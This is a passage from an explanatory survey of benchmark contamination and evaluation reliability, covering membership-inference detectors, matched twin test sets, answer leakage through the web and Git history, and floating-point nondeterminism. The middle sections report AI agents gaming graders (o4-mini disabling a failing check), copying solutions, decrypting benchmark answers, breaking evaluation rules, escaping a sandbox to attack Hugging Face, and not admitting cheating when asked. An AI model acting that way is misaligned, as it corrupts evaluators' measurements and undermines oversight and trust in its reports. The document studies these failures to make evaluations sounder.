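If a test has no built-in alarm, an investigator can look at the probabilities the model gives to the test items. Training on a text raises the probability the model gives it, so an unusually high probability suggests that the model was trained on that text. These tests are a form of *membership inference*. Some use the average log probability of all the tokens, and others use only the least likely tokens. Some divide the log probability by the text's size after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program, to allow for text that is predictable anyway.

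Checking these detectors requires models whose exposure to the test items is known. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that differed only in some inserted text, including items from standard benchmarks. They randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) used the pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens to compare five detectors on three benchmarks.

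They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unseen one, where 0.5 is chance. The detectors scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for items that had appeared 64 or 256 times, between 0.66 and 0.79 for items that had appeared 16 times, and between 0.52 and 0.56 for items that had appeared once. One detector compared the contaminated model with its clean partner, which an outside investigator could almost never do, and even this detector reached only 0.56 for items that had appeared once.

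A test of a whole benchmark can detect a signal that is too weak to identify individual items. With 500 seen and 500 comparable unseen items, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.018, so a value of 0.53 could easily be chance. With 4,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.006 and 0.53 would be clear evidence. But *Hubble* found that models memorise a text less well when it makes up a smaller part of the training data, so a single copy may be harder to detect among the trillions of tokens that commercial developers use. Larger models memorise more, which may make a copy easier to detect.

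The order of the items provides another clue. Braun describes a method by Oren and colleagues, who compared the probability a model gives to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. If the order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to give the highest probability to the published order than to any given shuffle. If the published order gets a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. The method needs no unseen items for comparison, and it works on a closed model if the API reveals the probabilities of the text. It can't detect items that reached the training data one at a time, in another format or as paraphrases.

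Developers who control the training can do more than detect contamination. Wei, Li and colleagues propose *spiking*, which means adding some test items to the training data on purpose, at random and at known rates. The developer uses these items to turn a familiarity score into a probability pᵢ that the model memorised item i. A second program, trained on clean items, estimates the probability qᵢ that the model would have answered correctly without the leak. With yᵢ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

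(1/n) Σ [pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ]

A correct answer with p = 0.8 and q = 0.5 then counts as 0.6 instead of 1. Dropping the items that look memorised would also work if they were as hard as the rest, but not if the leaked items were the hardest. The simplest familiarity predictors needed only about 10 spiked examples, while estimating q took much more data.

### Detectors that only separate old text from new

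Investigators rarely have both text that a model trained on and text it did not train on from the same source. Many published detectors were tested on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages in which the seen passages describe events before the model's training cutoff and the unseen ones describe later events. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple classifiers can separate the two groups without querying the model, because the groups differ in topic and vocabulary. A detector that succeeds on such data may therefore be detecting only whether a passage describes recent events.

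Braun's August 2026 preprint applies the same criticism to a newer method, which uses *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. An investigator trains a *probe*, a simple classifier, to separate suspect items from reference items by their activations. Liu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA with such a probe, against 0.655 for the best earlier method. When they tested it on models that had seen a random part of a benchmark once or twice, it scored 0.54 and 0.52, and the other detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.53.

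Braun proposes checking, before trusting any detector, whether a classifier can tell the two groups of items apart without using the suspect model, from features such as word choice, letter patterns and length. The classifier's accuracy was about 0.86 on WikiMIA, but between 0.49 and 0.52 on two pairs of samples from the training and held-out parts of the Pile, a public collection of text. A detector's success on WikiMIA is therefore not good evidence that it finds memorised text.

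Braun's own probe reads the activations before the model processes the answer. Otherwise, the probe might detect the model's ability to answer correctly, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Braun then measures how well the probe separates the groups at different layers of the model. To allow for ordinary differences in the text, Braun compares these results with how well the probe separates two groups of unseen items.

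Braun tried this on one of Oren's models, which had trained on 1,000 items from the benchmark PIQA either 7 or 50 times. One of four tests seemed to show contamination, with a p-value of 0.0075, but for items repeated 7 times rather than 50. Braun had treated the comparison between unseen groups as exact. When he allowed for its random error, the p-value rose to 0.0745, and none of the four tests was significant.

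These results suggest that items seen once or twice may be undetectable individually, even with full access to the model, but they don't establish a general limit. Braun tested one benchmark and one model with 1.4 billion parameters at the higher exposures. Likelihood detectors did well at 64 copies in the larger *Hubble* models, so his failure to detect even 50 copies may be due to a weakness of the probe.

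### Matched twins

A *matched twin* is a second set of items that models have not seen, built to the same specification as the public set. A model that relied on memorised items should do worse on the twin. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a twin of GSM8K, the public set of word problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Annotators hired by Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems with an estimated number of steps and wrote a new problem with the same number of steps, without help from a language model.

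Zhang and colleagues had other annotators solve each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and dropped the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The team kept 1,205 of these, chosen so that the answers would be about as large as in GSM8K, because models do worse with larger numbers. People who tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new problems don't seem to have been harder.

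Some models' accuracy was up to 8 points lower on the twin, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of 2024 dropped little or not at all. For a model with 80% accuracy, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 3 points, so an 8-point drop is clear evidence of an inflated score, while a 2-point drop is within the margin of error.

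The leading models may have seen GSM8K even though their scores didn't drop. Memorisation adds little to a high score, so a model with a true accuracy of 95% would gain only 1.5 points by memorising 30% of the test. Zhang and colleagues thought that strong models could probably solve new problems of this kind whether or not they had seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Twins are therefore least likely to reveal memorisation in strong models, where a capped benchmark is most likely to reveal it.

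A drop also doesn't show how the score became inflated. Zhang and colleagues found that models that assigned GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test items a fairly low probability. Its developers may have trained it on similar problems or reasoning. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems.

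Later comparisons have used dates instead of newly written twins. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) looked at forecasting questions from the 90 days before and after each model's cutoff. If a model remembers outcomes, its advantage over models used as controls should be larger before the cutoff than after it. With m for the model and c for the controls, the estimate is

(s̄ₘ − s̄c) before − (s̄ₘ − s̄c) after

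Subtracting the controls' scores adjusts for changes in the questions' difficulty. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs. But the result for GPT-5.5 depends on which controls are used. With archived real-time forecasts from its own model family as controls, it showed a significant jump of 0.078 or 0.108, depending on the analysis.

Braun recommends that makers of new benchmarks set aside a random subset of the items before release. This gives them a second test set that differs in difficulty only by chance, so they don't have to match new items to old ones years later.

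### Reciting the answers of SWE-bench Verified

An investigator without a twin of the test or access to a model's probabilities can still try to make the model repeat the test. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real faults from public Python projects that a model has to repair, with hidden tests to check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, citing faulty tests and contamination. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included roughly which release of the software had introduced it.

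OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original human fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to get details from the other model, and it could change the prompts or write the first words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. In cases rated as strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

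All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini received only a task's identifier and returned the problem and the exact corrected line of code. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a hint about a missing username, but it also supplied the fix's check for a missing password, which wasn't in the hint.

This is strong evidence that the models had trained on the repairs, but not that they had trained on the benchmark's own files. The repairs are also in the projects' public code, and a task's identifier contains the project's name and a number that could help a model recall the change. Training on either copy would affect the score in much the same way. OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, so nobody can calculate from this audit how much the scores were inflated.

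The same procedure found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, a newer set, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. This makes it less likely that the questioning itself produced the results. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

### When a test finds nothing

A negative result is stronger evidence that a model is uncontaminated when the detector catches a larger share of contaminated models. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has trained on a benchmark, and uses a detector that wrongly flags 5% of uncontaminated models. If the detector catches 95% of contaminated models, a negative result lowers the probability of contamination from 50% to 5%. If it catches only 8%, the probability falls to 49%.

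Braun therefore wants every negative result to come with a *detection floor*, the smallest number of exposures that the test would detect at least 80% of the time. Measuring the floor requires models with known exposure, preferably of the same family and size as the model under investigation. Without a detection floor, an investigator can report finding no sign of contamination with a particular test, but can't conclude that the model is uncontaminated.

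If a model scores about the same on the public test and its twin, the public score is probably not inflated by more than the margin of error, provided the two sets really match. The model may still have seen every item, but someone comparing scores may find it more useful to know about inflation than exposure. For closed models, questioning from outside can't rule out exposure, and Angulo and colleagues allow evaluators to record contamination as "unknown" when they report a score.

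## What if the system under test can look up the answers?

A model that never trained on a test can still find the answers while taking it. Evaluators now test many models as *agents*, which can run commands, edit files and often search the web.

Angulo and colleagues point out that an assessment of the other four contamination routes stays valid on a rerun, because those routes depend on the benchmark and the training data. With acquired contamination, a benchmark that gives a clean score offline can give a contaminated one when the agent has internet access. Even under identical settings, an agent may look for the answer in one run and not in the next.

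The answer may be in the test environment, on the open web, or on a system the agent isn't allowed to enter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Accounts differ on whether the agents were after the answers or the scoring program.

### Finding the answer or fooling the grader

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) separates two kinds of cheating. The first is acquired contamination, which Hamin and Edelman call *solution contamination* in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. The second is grader gaming, in which a model exploits a gap in the automated scoring. For instance, when OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, it disabled the check, and the tests passed.

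Under either definition, a model can cheat without breaking a stated rule or knowing it has done anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* explains that a measurement becomes invalid when the solution departs from what the evaluator intended, whatever the model understood. But the two kinds of cheating need different remedies. Cutting off the internet doesn't stop an agent from disabling a check, and a stricter grader can't tell a copied repair from an original one.

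CAISI searched its old *transcripts*, the records of what each agent wrote and did, for successful cheating:

| Test | How agents succeeded | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found solutions to hacking puzzles online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Produced the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

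CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the search. Several reviewer models read each transcript along with a list of known tricks, the original score and the intended solution. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI kept the cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every successful case in the table. The figures are lower bounds because the reviewer models may have missed some cases.

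The percentages also average over models that behaved differently. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI ran five models once on each of 498 tasks. Both successful lookups came from OpenAI's o3, and all five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so its own rate was 1%. The figure for CVE-Bench is high partly because there were only 15 tasks and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. On most of the tests, failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. For example, every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

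### Answers on the open web

Some tests require internet access. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions that test how well an agent finds information on the web. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running as several agents working together, had answered 11 of them from the benchmark's own materials. In two of these cases, the model identified the test and decrypted the answers.

The Decoder reports that the key was in publicly accessible source code, so a fair criticism of the more dramatic accounts is that nobody had securely hidden anything. The case is more useful as a lesson in where to store a key than as evidence of a model's skill at breaking codes.

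The effect on the score was small. Anthropic blocked the pages that had leaked the answers and reran the 11 questions. Opus 4.6 still got 8 of them right, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also had 11 flagged answers but got only 5 right on the rerun, which lowered its score from 82.62% to 82.07%.

Older tests are more exposed. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a web research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical benchmarks. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, a set taken from medical examinations, the agent opened a page that gave away the answer, and it got over 95% of those questions right. The commercial system Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another examination set.

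Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. That estimate is shaky because they compared questions where a leak occurred with questions where none did, and assumed that the two groups were equally hard. Their MedQA results cast doubt on that assumption. The agent scored 88.0% on questions where its searches turned up sites associated with benchmarks and 92.8% on the rest, perhaps because it searched more when a question was difficult. Anthropic avoids this problem by running the same questions again.

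### Fixes left in the code history

SWE-bench and its successors take their tasks from real faults that programmers have already repaired. Software projects usually record every change in a system called Git. If an evaluator copies a project into the test environment with its full history, the copy may include the later repair.

The AI company Poolside discovered such a leak when one of its models improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training but didn't improve on other benchmarks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* traced the jump to leftover history. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, so training had rewarded it for looking up the repair.

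The most detailed study of the effect on scores is Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, from Cursor, a company that sells a coding tool. Jain had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the project's history in 9%. The auditor concluded that the agent had retrieved 63% of its successful solutions. Jain then removed the history, blocked the internet except for sites that distribute software packages, and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

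Two other teams removed only the history. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) did this on SWE-Bench Pro in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) did it on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. None of the eight models in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored higher afterwards, which would be unlikely if the history had made no difference.

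| Study | Benchmark | Removed | Model | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | History and most internet access | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | History and most internet access | Opus 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro | History and most internet access | Opus 4.6 | Under 1 |
| Gupta and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | History | Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Multilingual | History and most internet access | Opus 4.7 | 4.3 |
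| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | History | Opus 4.7 | 8.0 |

For both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the study that removed less found the larger drop. The teams used different harnesses and prompts, and Jain notes that agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. Readers therefore can't subtract one study's drop from a score that came from another harness.

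Jain's drops may also be slightly off in either direction. Agents without the internet lose legitimate uses of it, such as reading documentation, which would make the drops too large. But a package site may offer a newer version of the project with the fault already fixed, which would make them too small. CAISI caught o3 using a package site this way.

### How many copied solutions were within reach?

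Copying can inflate a score by much less than the rate of copying. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% of the tasks and retrieved 63% of those solutions, so it copied the repair for about 55% of all tasks. If it could have solved none of these on its own, its score would have fallen to about 32%. It fell only to 73.0%, which suggests that the model could solve roughly three-quarters of them without copying.

Scale AI found something similar when it revised SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model had copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks it passed. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them (68%). On BrowseComp, the share still passed was 73% for Opus 4.6 and 45% for Sonnet 4.6, with only 11 questions for each model.

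Some results change between runs by chance, so it helps to count the changes in both directions. Dan and colleagues cite *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark, in which 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes after the leaks were closed. Chance alone would have produced about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so most of the 186 were probably due to the leaks.

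### Rule-breaking in cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at attempts to cheat as well as successes. In its cyber tests, a model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment, and rules set out which actions are within scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model it examined tried to break the rules in some runs. The attempts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI considers its rates lower bounds, because the AI monitor that read the transcripts may have missed some attempts.

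AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it attempted to cheat, while Jain found that newer Claude models gained far more from open access than older ones. Both findings could be right, because AISI counted attempts and Jain measured how much of the score depended on them. A more capable agent might succeed more often without trying more often.

Asking the models whether they had tried to cheat was unreliable. They didn't consistently admit the attempts, described them as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

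### Three time horizons from the same runs

Once an evaluator has found cheating, it still has to decide how to score it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run on the same harness. The result depended almost entirely on the scoring rule:

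| Treatment of cheating | Assumption about an honest attempt | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | It would have failed | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | It would have done as well as the other runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | It would have succeeded | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

A simplified example shows why the choice has such a large effect. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 8 honest successes, 6 cases of cheating and 6 failures. Its success rate is 8/20, or 40%, if cheating counts as failure; 8/14, or 57%, if METR discards the cheating runs; and 14/20, or 70%, if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is shorter than the length of these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other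 two.

METR normally counts cheating as failure. The coding results suggest that this may be too strict, since models could often solve the tasks they had cheated on, but nobody knows whether the same is true of METR's longest tasks. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several of those tasks, so the interval is very wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

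### Clean environments and separate graders

Evaluators need to remove a project's later history before the agent starts, but this doesn't catch every copy of the solution. *Maco-RL* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes models that recovered the missing code from build files and duplicate source folders. Its researchers removed these along with the history and any installed copies of the project. CAISI found a Cybench solution in a configuration file only after agents had discovered it. Each environment needs its own search, and a more capable agent may find something that the evaluator missed.

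A different weakness is that the original SWE-Bench Pro harness graded each solution in the environment the agent had just used, where changes outside the submitted code could affect the result. Dan and colleagues now copy only the submitted changes into a fresh environment and grade them there. In a few tasks, agents that couldn't download a software package had made a fake one, and their solutions passed in the original environments but failed in the fresh ones.

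A fresh environment doesn't help if the tests accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) sampled 100 of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 and found 23 that would pass an incorrect solution. One incorrect solution was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. The audit counted the tasks that an agent could game, which may be far more than agents actually game. Evaluators can reduce the number of gameable tasks by adding hidden tests with different values.

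### Limits on the network

Evaluators can either block known sources of answers or permit only approved connections. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, blocks GitHub's addresses, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that more powerful models may find other ways to game the test. A block list misses any copy of the answer that the evaluator doesn't know about. Dan and colleagues take the safer approach of permitting a connection only to the server that runs the model. When the network was open, 32 of 642 runs of Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites.

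The right limit on web access depends on the skill being tested. Programmers use the web at work, so a fully offline test may understate what an agent can do for them. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that the centre now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites. Network limits also protect people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber test with open internet access in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

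Clear rules in the prompt also help, because models may otherwise interpret the task differently. CAISI rewrote several of its prompts after finding that some rules were missing and others forbade reasonable behaviour. Angulo and colleagues don't accept such instructions as proof that a run was clean, because the instructions work only if the system under test obeys them.

### Reviewing and re-running

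For tests that need the open web, evaluators have to rely mainly on transcript review, which misses some cases. On one medical benchmark, Wang and colleagues' detector caught 83.3% of the answer leaks that people had identified. Anthropic's first review of Opus 4.6's single-agent BrowseComp runs missed three cases that an improved version of the review later found. CAISI's reviewer models became more reliable when they had access to the intended solution. But a transcript can't show that an agent stayed inside its environment if the agent could alter the transcript, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to monitor the environment's boundary separately.

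Evaluators who rerun flagged items can measure the honest result instead of assuming it. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of Opus 4.6's flagged answers wrong, the score would have been 85.94% instead of 86.57%. The new attempt should have the same time and computing budget as the first, and the evaluator has to accept its result, because repeating an item until the model succeeds would inflate the score again. Reviewers also need to read the new transcript, since the agent may have found another copy of the answer.

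### Disclosure for each run

Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form that goes with each score and covers the points their coders looked for in published documents. For acquired contamination, a useful entry would list what the agent could access, who reviewed the transcripts, and how the evaluator scored flagged runs.

Publishing the transcripts lets other people check these entries. When users discovered the history leak in SWE-bench Verified, they could use the public logs to see which leaderboard results it had affected. Other evaluators had run the same benchmark offline while CAISI's agents had internet access, and CAISI learned this only by reading the other evaluators' transcripts. The benchmark's documentation had not clearly specified either setting.

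## How much can numerical precision change a score?

Even if no answers have leaked, the *testbed* can change a score. The testbed is everything a test runs on, including the harness, the hardware, the model server and the grader. A change caused by the testbed rather than the system's ability is a *testbed artefact*. One of the hardest artefacts to notice comes from how a computer rounds when it adds numbers.

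### Floating-point numbers

A language model's weights and intermediate results are *floating-point numbers*, the computer's version of scientific notation. One bit records the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the remaining bits, called the mantissa, hold the significant digits. Because the mantissa has a fixed length, the computer must round most results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example with three significant digits, in which adding 1,230 and 23.4 produces 1,250 instead of 1,253.4.

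Three formats are common in language models:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Next number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 |

BF16 covers about the same range of sizes as FP32 in half the memory, but with far fewer significant digits. FP16 has steps eight times finer than BF16's but can't represent numbers above 65,504. Developers and evaluators commonly run models in BF16.

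### Why the order of addition matters

BF16 has no number between 1 and 1.0078, so it rounds anything below the midpoint, about 1.0039, down to 1. Take the sum 1 + 0.003 + 0.003, whose true value is 1.006. If the computer works from left to right, it gets 1.003 and rounds it to 1, then does the same again:

(1 + 0.003) + 0.003 → 1 + 0.003 → 1

If it adds the two small numbers first, their sum is large enough to pass the midpoint:

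1 + (0.003 + 0.003) → 1 + 0.006 → 1.0078

The same three numbers give two different results, and neither is exact. In FP32 both orders give 1.006 to six decimal places.

Most of a language model's computing time goes to calculating sums of thousands of products. A graphics processor divides each sum among many small cores and then combines the partial sums. The order of addition therefore depends on the *kernel*, the program that carries out one operation on the processor, and on how the kernel divides the work.

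### From a rounding error to a different answer

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Under *greedy decoding*, or temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can change the answer. In one BF16 run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote "have" instead.

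Each token depends on the ones before it, so after the swap the two runs can follow different lines of reasoning, and one may end in a wrong answer. Many swaps are harmless. Replacing "the" with "that", for example, may not change the score. But a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens per answer, and its two leading candidates for the next token are often nearly tied.

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues measured how much the top token's probability varied when they changed the hardware or batch size. For one reasoning model, the standard deviation was about 0.4 percentage points in BF16 and 0.05 in FP16. It was roughly seven times larger in BF16, close to the eightfold difference in the formats' step sizes. In BF16, nearly all of the model's answers diverged, on average after 65 tokens. In FP32, no more than about 6% diverged, and usually much later.

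### Twelve ways to run the same test

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on scores in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the non-reasoning models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The five benchmarks were AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500, and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

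They used two types of graphics processor (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), either two or four processors, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions. This makes 12 configurations, none of which should affect a model's ability. The table gives the standard deviation of the 12 scores, in percentage points, on two of the tests:

| Test and format | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
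|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 in BF16 | 4.60 | 9.15 | 1.92 | 1.71 |
| AIME'24 in FP16 | 6.00 | 5.74 | 1.30 | 0 |
| AIME'24 in FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MATH500 in BF16 | 1.59 | 1.04 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| MATH500 in FP16 | 0.73 | 1.12 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MATH500 in FP32 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is so large mainly because AIME'24 is short. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. On the four larger tests, the standard deviations of the BF16 scores were 1.0 to 2.3 points for the reasoning models and 0.4 to 1.4 for the other two models. For comparison, the sampling error of a 500-item test is 1.5 points at 87% accuracy.

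The scores of two runs can still differ by much more than one standard deviation. In six BF16 runs on A100 processors, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems, a range of nearly 17 percentage points. In FP32 it solved 13 every time.

A standard deviation from 12 runs is imprecise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 9.15 is about 6.5 to 15.5, so the difference between BF16 and FP16 for this model could be chance. The other reasoning model's scores varied more in FP16 than in BF16. The advantage of FP32 is much clearer because it appears for every model in the table.

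Rounding also changes how much a model writes. On AIME'24 in BF16, the lengths of the reasoning models' answers to the same question had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens, compared with about 120 to 210 for the other two models. A change of hardware could therefore explain a drop in reasoning length that a researcher attributes to a new method.

### Why a busy server gives different answers

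Yuan and colleagues changed the configuration deliberately, but answers also vary on a server where nobody has changed anything. The kernels that produce a language model's output normally add numbers in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got identical bits each time. This contradicts the usual explanation for the variation, which is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the processor adds their results as they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab quotes a sentence from Yuan and colleagues as an example of this explanation, though the mistake doesn't affect their measurements.

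The main cause is batch size. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. The number of other users online therefore changes the order in which each request's numbers are added, which changes the rounding.

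Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to the language model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 had "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 had "New York City".

The remedy is to make every kernel *batch-invariant*, so that it adds one request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. The three operations that need this change are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention (the step that combines information from earlier tokens). For attention over 1,000 tokens, an ordinary kernel might split the tokens into four parts of 250 for one batch and a different number of parts for another. A batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the parts, so it always uses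 three parts of 256 and one of 232.

With these kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical, but processing was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel.

The effect of load on a benchmark score depends on how many answers it changes and in which direction. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used server program, and got a different answer to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K. The score would have fallen by 2.5 points if every change had gone from right to wrong, and stayed the same if the changes had balanced.

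### Changed answers behind a steady score

The same thing happens in *diffusion language models*, which start from masked text and fill in many positions over several steps instead of writing one token after another. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran one such model, LLaDA, in several number formats. Overall accuracy on three question-answering tests had a standard deviation of only 0.06 to 0.23 points. Some answers changed from one wrong option to another, which didn't affect the score. When asked which trait a tall boy with a scar had most likely inherited, the model chose the scar in an 8-bit format and his intelligence in BF16 and FP16, but the correct answer was his height.

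Fang and colleagues contrast the steady accuracy with a much larger "sample-level" standard deviation, such as 0.44 on the PIQA test. This is weak evidence of instability because they calculate the deviation across items. A model that got 73% of the items right and never changed an answer would also have a standard deviation of √(0.73 × 0.27), or 0.44. Counting the answers that change between runs is a better measure of instability.

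In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) counted the changed decisions for two *decision models*, Clef-flash and Clef, which choose from a fixed set of options. They gave each model the same 2,400 questions under different conditions. Restarting the server or changing the server software, batch size or kernels altered between 0 and 0.92% of the decisions. The 16% of questions on which Clef-flash gave its top option a probability below 0.7 accounted for at least 86% of the changes in each compressed version of that model.

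### Scatter or a loss of ability?

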